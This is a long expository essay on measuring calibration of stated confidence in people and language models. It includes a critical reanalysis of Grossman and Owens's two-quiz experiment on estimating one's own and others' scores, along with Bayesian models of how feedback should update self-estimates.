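# Whether Learned Self-Assessment Transfers Between Related Tasks, and When to Trust a Model's Stated Confidence

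## What self-assessment is and what it means for it to transfer

Self-assessment is judging one's own performance. A student guesses her exam mark before seeing it, a doctor puts odds on a diagnosis, and a language model can attach "80% confident" to an answer. Psychologists treat the skill as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and have collected confidence ratings since the early days of their field. AI researchers have adopted many of the same measures because confident wrong answers mislead readers.

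People and models can both improve at self-assessment with feedback, but it is much less clear that the improvement carries over to another task. The source task is the one on which a person or model learned to assess itself, and the target task is the one on which someone tests whether that learning transferred. Suppose an evaluator marks a model's answers to a few hundred questions and finds that its confidence was accurate. Whether she can rely on its confidence on a similar set of unmarked questions depends on why it was accurate on the first set, and quite different causes can produce the same accuracy.

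### Single answers and whole scores

*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes two ways to collect self-estimates. A researcher can ask participants what percentage of a series they got right, or ask how confident they are after every item. Someone who correctly estimates that she remembered 75% of a set of face-name pairs may still have no idea which quarter she got wrong. Work on language models mostly uses the item-by-item method, and "stated confidence" means the probability a model gives in its output that its answer is correct.

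Self-assessments also differ in when they are made. A prior estimate comes before the task, an interim estimate after the task but before any feedback, and a posterior estimate after feedback. Moore and Healy used these stages in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), in an experiment with ten-question trivia quizzes. Participants spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the probability-weighted average as the estimate.

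Moore and Healy also sorted out what "overconfidence" means, since the literature had used the word in three ways. Overestimation is an estimate above the score actually achieved: a student thinks she got five questions right and got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself higher relative to others than one's performance warrants. Their formula for it subtracts the real difference from the believed one:

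$$\text{overplacement} = (\text{own estimate} - \text{estimate of other}) - (\text{own score} - \text{other's score})$$

A student who expects 7 for herself and 5 for a classmate, when both get 6, has overplaced herself by two points. If she had beaten the classmate by two, her overplacement would be zero, because she would have been right about the difference. Overprecision is too much certainty about an estimate, whether the estimate is too high or too low. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right number 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

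Overestimation, which is thinking one's score is higher than it is, differs from overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high relative to others. On hard quizzes, people tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low, and on easy quizzes both errors reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people knowing even less about others' performance than about their own. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases in *The End of Overconfidence* and found that the relationship between the two errors also depends on how it is calculated. Overestimation (self-estimate minus true score) and overplacement (self-estimate minus estimate of others) correlated at +0.25 across individual cases, but at −0.98 when they averaged the estimates at each level of true score. A training programme that corrects overestimation therefore does not necessarily correct overplacement, and could conceivably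 make it worse.

When confidence is measured item by item, no analysis can separate overestimation from excessive precision. Suppose someone must say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and is too sure of her answer. She has both overestimated her chance of being right and been too precise. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of studies of overestimation measured confidence this way. Nearly all work on stated confidence in models does too, so calling a model "overconfident" normally covers both errors.

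### Measuring stated confidence

Take $N$ answers. Write $c_i$ for the confidence stated on answer $i$, as a number between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ for the result: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the confidence gap, mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

The gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. A model with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right on 70% of each half, the gap is zero even though every stated confidence is off by 20 points.

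Calibration is the stricter requirement that confidence agree with frequency at each level: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it. One sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

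$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

The model just described has an ECE of 0.20. ECE depends on the choice of bins. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) scored the same 842 questions with 15 bins and then with 10, and the ECE of one confidence signal fell from 0.050 to 0.034. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by stating high confidence on everything.

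The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Its great merit is that it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score passes the stricter test, and the algebra is short. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster states $c$, her expected penalty is

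$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the term $(c-p)^2$ depends on what she states, and it is zero when $c = p$. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. If the penalty were the plain distance between $c$ and $z$ instead of the squared distance, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Moore and Healy therefore used a proper rule, which paid participants between $0 and $2 for each set of predictions, with the highest expected payment for an honest one.

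Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence statement leaves AUC unchanged because the ranking stays the same.

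### A model that always says 80%

A model that states 80% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated on task A if it is right 80% of the time there. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is zero, and so is its ECE. Its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie. If the same model is right 55% of the time on task B, it is overconfident there by 25 points.

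A hypothetical sorting model is also right on 80% of task A. It states 95% confidence on four fifths of the items and 20% on the rest, and its answers in each group are right at the stated rate.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model, task A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Constant model, task B | 80% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Sorting model, task A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |

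The two models have the same ECE on task A, but their Brier scores differ because the Brier score measures sorting as well as calibration. It equals the calibration error, minus sorting power (which statisticians call resolution), plus the unpredictability of the task. On task A, both models have zero calibration error and the unpredictability is 0.16 for both, but resolution improves the sorting model's score by 0.09.

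Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks, though. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since some sets are harder to predict than others. The constant model's score worsens by 0.15 from A to B. Of that, 0.0875 arises because results on B are closer to a coin toss, and even a forecaster who knew to say 55% every time on B would have had that increase. Miscalibration accounts for only the remaining 0.0625, which is 0.25 squared.

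Real models can come close to the constant one. Ghosh and Garg's team compared confidence expressed in words with the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, in five small open models. Confidence in words had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a counterpart to the shift from A to B. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for calibration, then compared its results on two mathematics benchmarks of unequal difficulty. The share of problems solved at the first attempt was 39.1% lower on the harder benchmark, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

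### What might carry over

The average level of confidence transfers most easily between tasks, but it is the least informative thing to transfer. Suppose feedback on task A lowers the constant model's stated confidence from 95% to 80%. Its overconfidence on task B then falls from 40 points to 25. An evaluator might well report this real improvement as transfer, but the model has only learned to state lower numbers. On a task where it is right 95% of the time, the same change would create 15 points of underconfidence where there had been none.

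Discrimination is more useful than calibration because an evaluator can correct calibration afterwards. If a model's confidence still ranks its answers well on task B but is too high or too low overall, she can grade a sample of answers from B and adjust the numbers to fit. She can't repair a poor ranking this way. Lowering the constant model's confidence from 80% to 55% fixes its calibration on B but doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

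Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that AUC shifts with performance on the task itself. Someone who answers at chance cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. A lower AUC on a harder target task therefore doesn't prove that self-monitoring got worse. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure of efficiency, which compares the evidence reflected in a person's confidence with the evidence that went into her answers. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind her answers is not reflected in her confidence.

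When people say that a model "knows what it knows", they usually mean that it knows its own ability. A model could achieve good calibration and a good AUC without this knowledge by tracking which questions are hard in general, stating low confidence on obscure questions and high confidence on famous ones. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, devised a way to check for this by comparing versions of one model saved at different points in its training. They kept only the questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. A question's general difficulty is the same for both versions, so it cannot explain which of them was right.

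On a full set of Jeopardy questions, using one model's probability of producing its answer as a measure of confidence gave an AUC of 0.886, about as good as an estimator trained on the same versions of the model it was tested on (0.890). On the questions where the versions differed, the AUCs fell to 0.760 and 0.825, so much of the apparent self-knowledge on the full set was probably knowledge about the questions. Even 0.760 may overstate the model's self-knowledge, because on another set of trivia questions, a rule based only on how late in training each version came reached 0.783.

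If the constant model could assess its own ability, its confidence would fall towards 55% on task B before anyone had marked any of its answers there.

### Near and far

The similarity between the source and target tasks also matters. Educational psychologists call transfer near when the two tasks are highly similar and far when they are not. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) gives the move from school subjects to settings outside school as an example of far transfer. The boundary is not sharp. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which tasks can differ, and argues that it is therefore misguided to give a single figure for the size of "far transfer."

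For self-assessment, near transfer means new questions of the same kind, as when a model learns on some trivia questions and is tested on others from the same collection. Far transfer means a new subject, a new answer format or a new kind of judgment. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) built their tests around these differences in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained models on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on unseen questions from those sources and on medical, legal and truthfulness questions.

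They also varied the kind of judgment the model makes. In one task, the model gives a number for its confidence in a single answer. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The second task doesn't ask for a number, so a habit of stating lower numbers doesn't help, and the constant model, which rates every question alike, could only guess.

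## The two-quiz experiment on estimating one's own score and another's

Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, used two quizzes of the same kind to test near transfer in people. Some participants estimated their own scores and others estimated the score of a stranger in the room. Everyone received feedback on the first quiz before taking the second. By the second quiz, estimates of strangers were right on average, while people estimating their own scores were still too optimistic. Grossman and Owens concluded that people learn from feedback how they did on a quiz, but not how good they are at quizzes. Their data show clearly that people overestimated themselves, but the evidence for the conclusion about learning is much weaker.

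### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran in twelve sessions of about 75 minutes at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each session had 11 participants, except one with 9. They had ten minutes to answer ten multiple-choice questions from a book of Mensa puzzles. One puzzle is to find the average speed of a man who drives thirty miles in half an hour and takes an hour to drive home (40 miles per hour). Participants got about half the questions right. The second quiz had new questions from the same book.

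In six sessions, participants estimated their own scores. In the other six, each participant estimated the score of an anonymous colleague in the same room, with a different colleague for each quiz. These participants also took the quizzes, so they knew what the questions were like.

Each participant made a prior, an interim and a posterior estimate for each quiz. Before the posterior estimate, the experimenter handed her a slip of paper showing the true score plus −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Participants knew that each of these was equally likely. No participant saw an actual score until the session was over, so when she made her prior estimate for the second quiz, she had only her experience of the first quiz and one noisy score to go on.

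### Stating beliefs and getting paid for them

Like Moore and Healy, Grossman and Owens asked participants to assign a probability to each of the eleven possible scores. They used the mean of that distribution as the participant's estimate.

For each quiz, the researchers picked one of the three estimates at random and paid, in dollars,

$$1 + 5p_x - w$$

where $p_x$ is the probability the participant gave to the true score and $w$ is the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. Someone who was certain of the right score earned $5, and someone who was certain of a wrong one earned nothing. In one example from the instructions, the true score is 5 and a participant has put 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8. Her $w$ is 0.30, so she earns 1 + 0.50 − 0.30, or $1.20.

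The instructions told participants that honest reports paid the most, and Grossman and Owens (2010), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, an earlier draft, call the rule incentive-compatible. As printed, it isn't. A participant who believes $q_i$ and reports $p_i$ expects to earn

$$1 + 5\sum_i q_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the 5 were a 2, the expected payment would be highest when $p_i = q_i$, and the rule would be proper. With a 5, participants can expect more money if they overstate the probability of the score they think most likely. Someone who thinks 6 is 70% likely and 5 is 30% likely expects $3.32 if she reports those probabilities and $3.50 if she reports 100% for 6. This may not have mattered much, since Grossman and Owens doubted that many participants understood the formula and thought most would trust the advice. Any who exaggerated reported distributions that were too narrow, but the incentive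 to do so was the same in both conditions.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Whole distributions make it possible to calculate how a participant should respond to the slip. If the slip has a 4 on it, the true score is between 2 and 6. The five noise values are equally likely, so the slip gives no reason to favour any of those five scores over another. Bayes' rule therefore sets the probability of every other score to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. With $b(s)$ for the interim probability of score $s$, and $f$ for the number on the slip, the posterior probability is

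$$b^*(s) = \frac{b(s)}{\sum_{k=f-2}^{f+2} b(k)} \quad \text{if } |s-f| \le 2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a participant finishes the quiz and puts 10% on a score of 4, 20% on 5, 30% on 6, 25% on 7 and 15% on 8. Her estimate is 6.15. Her slip has a 4 on it, which rules out 7 and 8. Scaling the remaining 60% up to 100% gives 16.7% on 4, 33.3% on 5 and 50% on 6, so her new estimate is 5.33. If she scored 4, her overestimation has fallen from 2.15 to 1.33.

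Disappointing feedback doesn't always call for a change in beliefs. In Grossman and Owens's example, a participant assigns a 50% chance to a score of 6 and 50% to a 7, then receives feedback of 5. Both scores are within two points of 5, so her beliefs should stay the same.

The rule gives no result if a participant had put zero probability on every score within two points of the number on the slip. That happened in 30 of the 189 cases that Grossman and Owens analysed, where a case is one participant on one quiz.

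### What participants believed about themselves and others

The table gives average overestimation in questions out of ten, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Prior | Interim | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, quiz 1 | 1.57 (0.33) | 1.18 (0.26) | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Own score, quiz 2 | 1.18 (0.34) | 1.08 (0.32) | 0.65 (0.22) |
| Colleague's score, quiz 1 | 0.88 (0.41) | −0.19 (0.41) | −0.10 (0.21) |
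| Colleague's score, quiz 2 | −0.02 (0.43) | −0.28 (0.45) | −0.01 (0.17) |

People overestimated their own scores at every stage of both quizzes. The appendix of the 2011 draft breaks the results down by quiz, and the pattern holds there too. The experiment used four quizzes, and each was the first quiz for some participants and the second for others, which makes eight groups. All eight overestimated their own scores before the quiz, after it and after feedback.

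People overestimated their colleagues' scores before the first quiz but stopped doing so once they had taken it, even before anyone handed them a slip. Seeing the questions apparently corrected their view of how a typical person would do, but it removed only a quarter of the overestimation of their own scores.

*Bayesian Overconfidence* offers an explanation of how people could overestimate themselves without self-flattery. In its model, a score depends on how hard the task is for everyone and how good the individual is at it. The model predicts that someone who meets an unexpectedly hard task will overestimate her own score but also believe she did worse than her peers. The Mensa quizzes were harder than participants expected, so the model can account for their overestimates of their own scores, but not for the lower estimates of colleagues' scores. After the first quiz, people thought on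 average that they had scored 6.1 themselves, while those judging a colleague guessed 5.0. Different people made the two kinds of estimate, but the model still predicts higher estimates for colleagues.

Estimates that are right on average can still be far off individually, and squared error measures how far. Grossman and Owens don't give a formula for it, but their figures are consistent with averaging the squared distance between each possible score and the true one, weighted by the probability the participant gave to that score.

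| Mean squared error | Prior | Interim | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, quiz 1 | 10.11 | 6.00 | 3.71 |
| Own score, quiz 2 | 8.26 | 6.70 | 3.61 |
| Colleague's score, quiz 1 | 12.52 | 11.42 | 4.21 |
| Colleague's score, quiz 2 | 11.07 | 11.80 | 2.78 |

After taking a quiz, people estimated their own scores much more accurately than a colleague's, even though they were optimistic. They remembered which questions had stumped them and knew nothing about the colleague.

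The average errors in estimating colleagues' scores are near zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. One group of ten averaged 8.40 on its quiz, but its members had expected their colleagues to average 5.11 beforehand and estimated 4.98 afterward. On two of the other quizzes, people in the same position had overestimated their colleagues' scores by about 1.2 points beforehand. Together, these errors produce the −0.02 average in the first table. Without the high-scoring group, people would have overestimated their colleagues' scores by an average of 0.84 before the second quiz, about as much as before the first. It would be wrong to exclude the group for doing unexpectedly well, but the result isn't robust because it depends on ten people.

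Participants' earnings also suggest that they knew little beforehand. Spreading probability evenly over all eleven scores would have guaranteed $1.36. Participants' prior estimates earned them an average of $1.29 for their own scores and $1.42 for a colleague's. After feedback, an even spread over the five scores still possible would have earned $1.80, and participants earned $1.87 for their own scores and $2.20 for a colleague's.

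### Unlucky feedback

A participant's posterior estimate also shows how lucky she thinks her feedback was. The woman in the worked example received a 4 and then estimated 5.33, so she believes the slip understated her score by 1.33 points. The real noise averages zero, but people estimating their own scores believed, on average, that their slips were 0.65 points too low, about 13% of the average score. People estimating a colleague's score thought the slips were 0.11 points too high, which is within the margin of error.

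Participants were overconfident after feedback mainly because they had been overconfident before it, rather than because they credited themselves for good results and blamed luck for bad ones. The woman in the example followed Bayes' rule exactly. Someone who starts with too high an estimate and then receives accurate feedback should still believe that her score is in the upper part of the possible range. In the 78 own-score cases that have a benchmark, participants thought their slips were 0.39 too low on average, and Bayes' rule implied 0.43.

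In the 12 own-score cases without a benchmark, every participant had put all her probability more than two points above the number on the slip she then received. These participants scored 3.25 on average, estimated after the quiz that they had scored 6.43, and received slips that averaged 2.42. They then lowered their estimates to 4.75, which was still slightly too high, since the highest scores their slips allowed averaged only 4.42.

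In the 2011 draft, Grossman and Owens add these cases to the comparison by replacing the missing benchmark with a stand-in that puts all the probability on the possible score nearest to what the participant had believed. They calculate that, under Bayes' rule and this stand-in, participants should have thought their slips were only 0.05 points too low on average. Participants actually reported 0.65, which Grossman and Owens take as a hint that people protect their egos. The 0.05 appears to be a mistake, because the nearest possible score is two points above the slip for all 12 participants. Averaging 12 slips that are 2 points too low with 78 that are 0.43 too low gives 0.64, almost exactly what participants reported.

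The three versions of the paper differ somewhat on whether people process feedback with a bias. In the 2010 draft, Grossman and Owens conclude that participants responded similarly to good and bad news, although earlier experiments on people's rank relative to others had found a weaker response to bad news. In the 2011 version, they see limited evidence of bias, mostly in the small group with very inaccurate beliefs. The published article, Grossman and Owens (2012), *An unlucky feeling*, takes a similar view in its abstract, attributing the unlucky feeling largely to overconfident prior beliefs and limiting biased updating to the participants with the worst-calibrated beliefs. Haverford College's catalogue lists the article as Owens and Grossman (2012), *An Unlucky Feeling*. Its summary includes both causes but doesn't mention that the second applies to few people.

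In *No evidence of biased updating in beliefs about absolute performance*, Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud later set out to replicate the benchmark result and test whether it held under several changes to the experiment. As the title indicates, they also found no bias.

### Learning about a score but not about ability

Grossman and Owens base their conclusion about transfer on two comparisons between the quizzes. From the first quiz to the second, people's prior overestimation of a colleague's score fell from 0.88 to −0.02, but that of their own score fell only from 1.57 to 1.18. The squared error of their estimates after feedback fell from 4.21 to 2.78 for colleagues' scores, but only from 3.71 to 3.61 for their own. Grossman and Owens infer that people use feedback to revise their beliefs about a particular performance but not about the ability that produced it. If so, someone could get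 accurate feedback for years, correct her view of each result, and still start the next task overconfident.

They also write in the 2011 draft that feedback on the first quiz eliminated self-overestimation, and that it then returned almost to its old level. But in their table, self-overestimation after that feedback was still 0.68, more than three standard errors above zero.

Nor did people start the second quiz as optimistic as ever. Prior estimates are the best place to look for transfer, because participants make them before they have seen the new questions. Averages calculated from the appendix show how far expectations moved:

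| | Expected before quiz 1 | Believed about quiz 1 after feedback | Expected before quiz 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 6.51 | 5.62 | 6.05 |
| Colleague's score | 6.10 | 5.12 | 5.39 |

After revising their estimates of the first quiz, both groups also lowered their expectations for the second. People judging themselves lowered their expectations by 0.46 points, about halfway to the score they now believed they had got on the first quiz. People judging a colleague lowered theirs by 0.71 points, about 70% of the way to the score they now believed the colleague had got.

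Some difference would be reasonable. A student has years of exam results to tell her how good she is at puzzles, so one more quiz shouldn't change her mind much. She knows nothing about a stranger except that the last quiz was hard. Grossman and Owens acknowledge this but reject it as the explanation, based on how far squared errors exceeded what Bayes' rule would have produced. For estimates of colleagues' scores, the excess fell from 1.02 after the first quiz's feedback to 0.20 after the second's. For people's own scores, it stayed about the same, at 0.86 and then 0.94.

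That comparison can't settle the question, because the benchmark starts from a participant's interim beliefs, however inflated, and measures only how she uses the slip. She could therefore match the benchmark perfectly on both quizzes without learning anything about her own ability.

The same problem affects all the posterior estimates. A participant who put 100% on the number on her slip would have an average squared error of about 2, because the squares of the five noise values (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4) average 2. That is better than participants managed at any point in the experiment. The fall from 4.21 to 2.78 for colleagues may therefore have happened just because people learned to trust the slip. Grossman and Owens describe the fall similarly in the 2010 draft, as an improvement in how participants incorporate feedback about others.

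The squared errors of estimates made before feedback give no evidence that people learned less about themselves than about their colleagues. From the first quiz to the second, the squared error of prior estimates fell by 18% for people's own scores and by 12% for colleagues' scores. The error of interim estimates rose slightly for both.

### Whether the difference is real

Grossman and Owens test whether estimates improved within each condition. They don't test whether they improved more in one condition than in the other, which is what their conclusion requires. Their standard errors allow a rough check. Prior overestimation fell by 0.90 for colleagues and by 0.39 for people's own scores, a difference of 0.51. If the four averages involved are independent, the standard error of that difference is

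$$\sqrt{0.41^2 + 0.43^2 + 0.33^2 + 0.34^2} \approx 0.76$$

The difference is smaller than its standard error. The 95% range runs from about −1.0 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with much more learning about others, and also with much more learning about oneself. The same calculation for squared error gives no clear difference at any stage:

| | Improvement, own score | Improvement, colleague's score | Difference | Standard error |
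|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior overestimation | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Prior squared error | 1.85 | 1.45 | −0.40 | 2.9 |
| Interim squared error | −0.70 | −0.38 | 0.32 | 2.7 |
| Posterior squared error | 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.4 |

The averages aren't independent, since the same people took both quizzes, and someone who is too optimistic on one is probably too optimistic on the other. This would make the true standard errors smaller. But even if the errors on the two quizzes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for prior overestimation would still be 0.54, slightly more than the difference.

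Part of the 0.51 also has nothing to do with beliefs. According to the appendix, scores in the sessions where people judged a colleague rose from 5.22 on the first quiz to 5.47 on the second, while in the own-score sessions they slipped from 4.94 to 4.88. If colleagues happen to do better, overestimation of them shrinks even if nobody has learned anything. These changes in scores account for slightly more than half of the difference between the conditions. (The main text of the draft has different averages for the own-score sessions, 4.68 and then 5.20, but only the appendix figures are consistent with the published overestimation.)

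The samples are small, too. The first quiz has 50 own-score cases and 54 colleague cases, and the second has 40 and 45. An error in four sessions gave some participants a wrong score, so Grossman and Owens dropped 59 observations. Their description of the sessions implies that 201 observations should remain, but their tables contain 189, and they don't explain the missing 12.

The design also had two limitations that more participants wouldn't have fixed. Everyone received feedback on the first quiz, so the experiment can't separate what people learned from the feedback slip from what they learned by taking the quiz. For estimates of colleagues, most of the learning seems to have come from taking the quiz. Grossman and Owens also acknowledge that they didn't ask participants how similar they expected the two quizzes to be. A participant who blamed her poor result on a few unfair riddles,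 and expected the next ten questions to be fairer, had a reason to stay optimistic that was unrelated to her ego.

A larger experiment could at least settle whether people learn less about themselves than about others. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.51 would require roughly 17 times as many participants, again assuming independence. It would be hard to bring that many people into a laboratory, but an evaluator could easily give a language model that many quizzes.

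## Why feedback changes self-estimates and estimates of others differently

After a bad result, people may still expect to do well because they already know a lot about their own ability, or because they want to protect a flattering opinion of themselves. Neither reason applies when they judge a stranger, so either could explain why feedback changes self-estimates and estimates of others differently.

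### From one score to the next

A simple model treats a score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{ability} + \text{ease of the task} + \text{luck}$$

Suppose a woman expects to score $m$ and scores $x$. The surprise is $x - m$, and she has to decide how much of it to put down to her ability, because only ability will certainly be the same next time. If the three parts are independent and her uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule divides the surprise among them in proportion to how uncertain she was about each. Her estimate for a new task is then

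$$m + w\,(x - m), \qquad w = \frac{V_A}{V_A + V_D + V_L}$$

where $V_A$, $V_D$ and $V_L$ are the variances of her beliefs about ability, difficulty and luck. If she expected 6.5 and scored 4.5, the surprise is −2. With $w = 0.25$ she should expect 6.0 next time, and with $w = 0.75$ she should expect 5.0. She believes the 4.5 completely in both cases. Blaming luck or difficulty lowers $w$, and that is enough to stop what she learned about one score from carrying over to the next.

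The same person could have both values of $w$. Suppose she is fairly sure of her own ability, so its variance is 1, while difficulty has a variance of 2 and luck has a variance of 1. Her $w$ for herself is then 1/4. If her uncertainty about a stranger's ability has a variance of 9, her $w$ for him is 9/12, or 3/4. The same disappointing score should therefore lower her estimate of the stranger three times as much as her estimate of herself. This may be why Grossman and Owens's participants revised their expectations less for themselves than for their colleagues.

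The value of $w$ also depends on how similar she expects the next task to be. If she is sure that the next quiz will be exactly as hard as the last one, the part of the surprise due to difficulty also applies to that quiz. Her $w$ for herself then rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and she should expect 5.0 instead of 6.0, although her opinion of her own ability is the same in both cases.

Repetition also raises the weight on the evidence, because luck and difficulty average out over many quizzes. Well-informed people can reasonably ignore most of one bad result, but not fifty of them. After $n$ scores, she should have moved $n/(n+3)$ of the way from her original expectation to her average result. After nine quizzes averaging 4.5 she should expect 5.0, and after 57 she should expect 4.6.

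### Knowing less about other people

Moore and Healy apply the same reasoning to a single quiz. In their theory of overconfidence, people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's, and a score is the quiz's average score plus a personal part that combines skill and luck. Because the theory doesn't separate the two, it doesn't predict how much of a result should carry over to the next quiz, but it does predict how far people's estimates should be from the truth just after they take one.

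A person who has finished a quiz has a gut feeling $y$ about her score, which is right on average but noisy. Let $v_S$ be the variance of the quiz's average score, $v_P$ that of the personal part, and $v_E$ that of the error in the gut feeling. Her best estimates are

$$\text{own score: } m + \frac{v_S + v_P}{v_S + v_P + v_E}(y - m) \qquad \text{another's score: } m + \frac{v_S}{v_S + v_P + v_E}(y - m)$$

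(The paper prints a different weight for a person's own score. That weight can't be right, because she would then doubt her score even if her gut feeling were perfect.) The weight is smaller for the other person because his skill and luck are unrelated to hers.

Suppose everyone expects to score 5 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard, and everyone gets 1. If the variances are 4, 3 and 1, a woman whose gut feeling is accurate will estimate 1.5 for herself and 3 for someone else. An experimenter then announces that everyone scored 1. Her estimate of her own score falls by half a point, and her estimate of the other person's by two points. News about the task's difficulty changes her estimate of the other person more because she had already learned most of what she could about her own score by taking the quiz.

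To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 quizzes each, on topics from science to music. After each quiz, but before any feedback on it, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table shows how many points each estimate changed for a one-point difference in each factor, with the other two held constant.

| | Estimate of own score | Estimate of another's score |
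|---|---|---|
| What the participant expected beforehand | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| The participant's actual score | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| The average score on the quiz | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The results agree with the theory. How well people in general did on a quiz had almost no separate effect on participants' estimates of their own scores, but a considerable effect on their estimates of someone else's. From before the quiz to just after it, though, participants changed their self-estimates by 3.43 points on average and their estimates of the other person by 2.63. So self-estimates aren't necessarily harder to change. They respond more to taking a quiz, which leaves less for later feedback to correct.

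The theory predicts little benefit from feedback, since people who already use their information well have little room to improve. Participants in this experiment learned both scores after every round, and Moore and Healy found no steady decline in errors over the 18 rounds. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores by 1.15 points in the first three rounds and by 0.63 in the last three, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Participants also had little general overconfidence to correct, since before the quizzes they expected to score 5.36 on average and they scored about 5.16. Their errors came mainly from not knowing whether the next quiz would be easy or hard, which they couldn't learn from feedback on earlier quizzes.

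### Protecting a favourable view of oneself

The rival explanation is that people discount bad news about themselves because they don't like it. Someone who does badly decides that the quiz was unfair, but when she does well, she never decides that it was too generous. In the model, her $w$ is then lower for bad surprises than for good ones.

Giving good news more weight than bad would make overconfidence last. Take a woman whose true average is 5 and who scores 7 on half her quizzes and 3 on the other half. Suppose she moves her expectation 25% of the way towards a score that beats it but only 10% of the way towards one that falls short. Her expectation will drift until the upward and downward moves balance, at about 5.9, and will stay around there however many accurate scores she sees. If she gave good and bad news equal weight, it would settle around 5.

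Two well-known experiments found this kind of behaviour in beliefs about rank. *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) found that people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news about themselves but discounted bad news. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius and colleagues) found the same bias towards good news, and that people responded too weakly to both good and bad news. However, Cavalan and colleagues found no bias in beliefs about absolute scores. This may be because people mind being worse than others more than they mind getting a low score, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

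A weak response to feedback doesn't by itself favour either explanation, because a person who knows herself well should also respond weakly. The two explanations make different predictions about other observations:

| | People know more about themselves | People protect their self-view |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad surprises of the same size | Equal responses | Weaker response to the bad one |
| A new task, where people know as little about themselves as about a stranger | Estimates of both respond equally | Self-estimates respond less to bad news |
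| Many rounds of accurate feedback | Overestimation fades | Some overestimation remains |

The second row is the most direct test of why estimates of oneself and others differ. The two-quiz experiment couldn't provide this test because its participants knew more about themselves than about their colleagues and also had more reason to care about themselves.

### Repeated competitions

In *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions*, Rose and Windschitl (2008) studied people's estimates of their chance of beating a particular opponent at trivia. Each category had exactly one winner, so the correct average estimate was 50%. In the first round of their first study, participants gave themselves a 58% chance in easy categories such as pop music and a 26% chance in hard ones such as Russian literature. They apparently forgot that an easy category is easy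 for the opponent too. Rose and Windschitl measured this bias as the difference between the two figures, 32 points.

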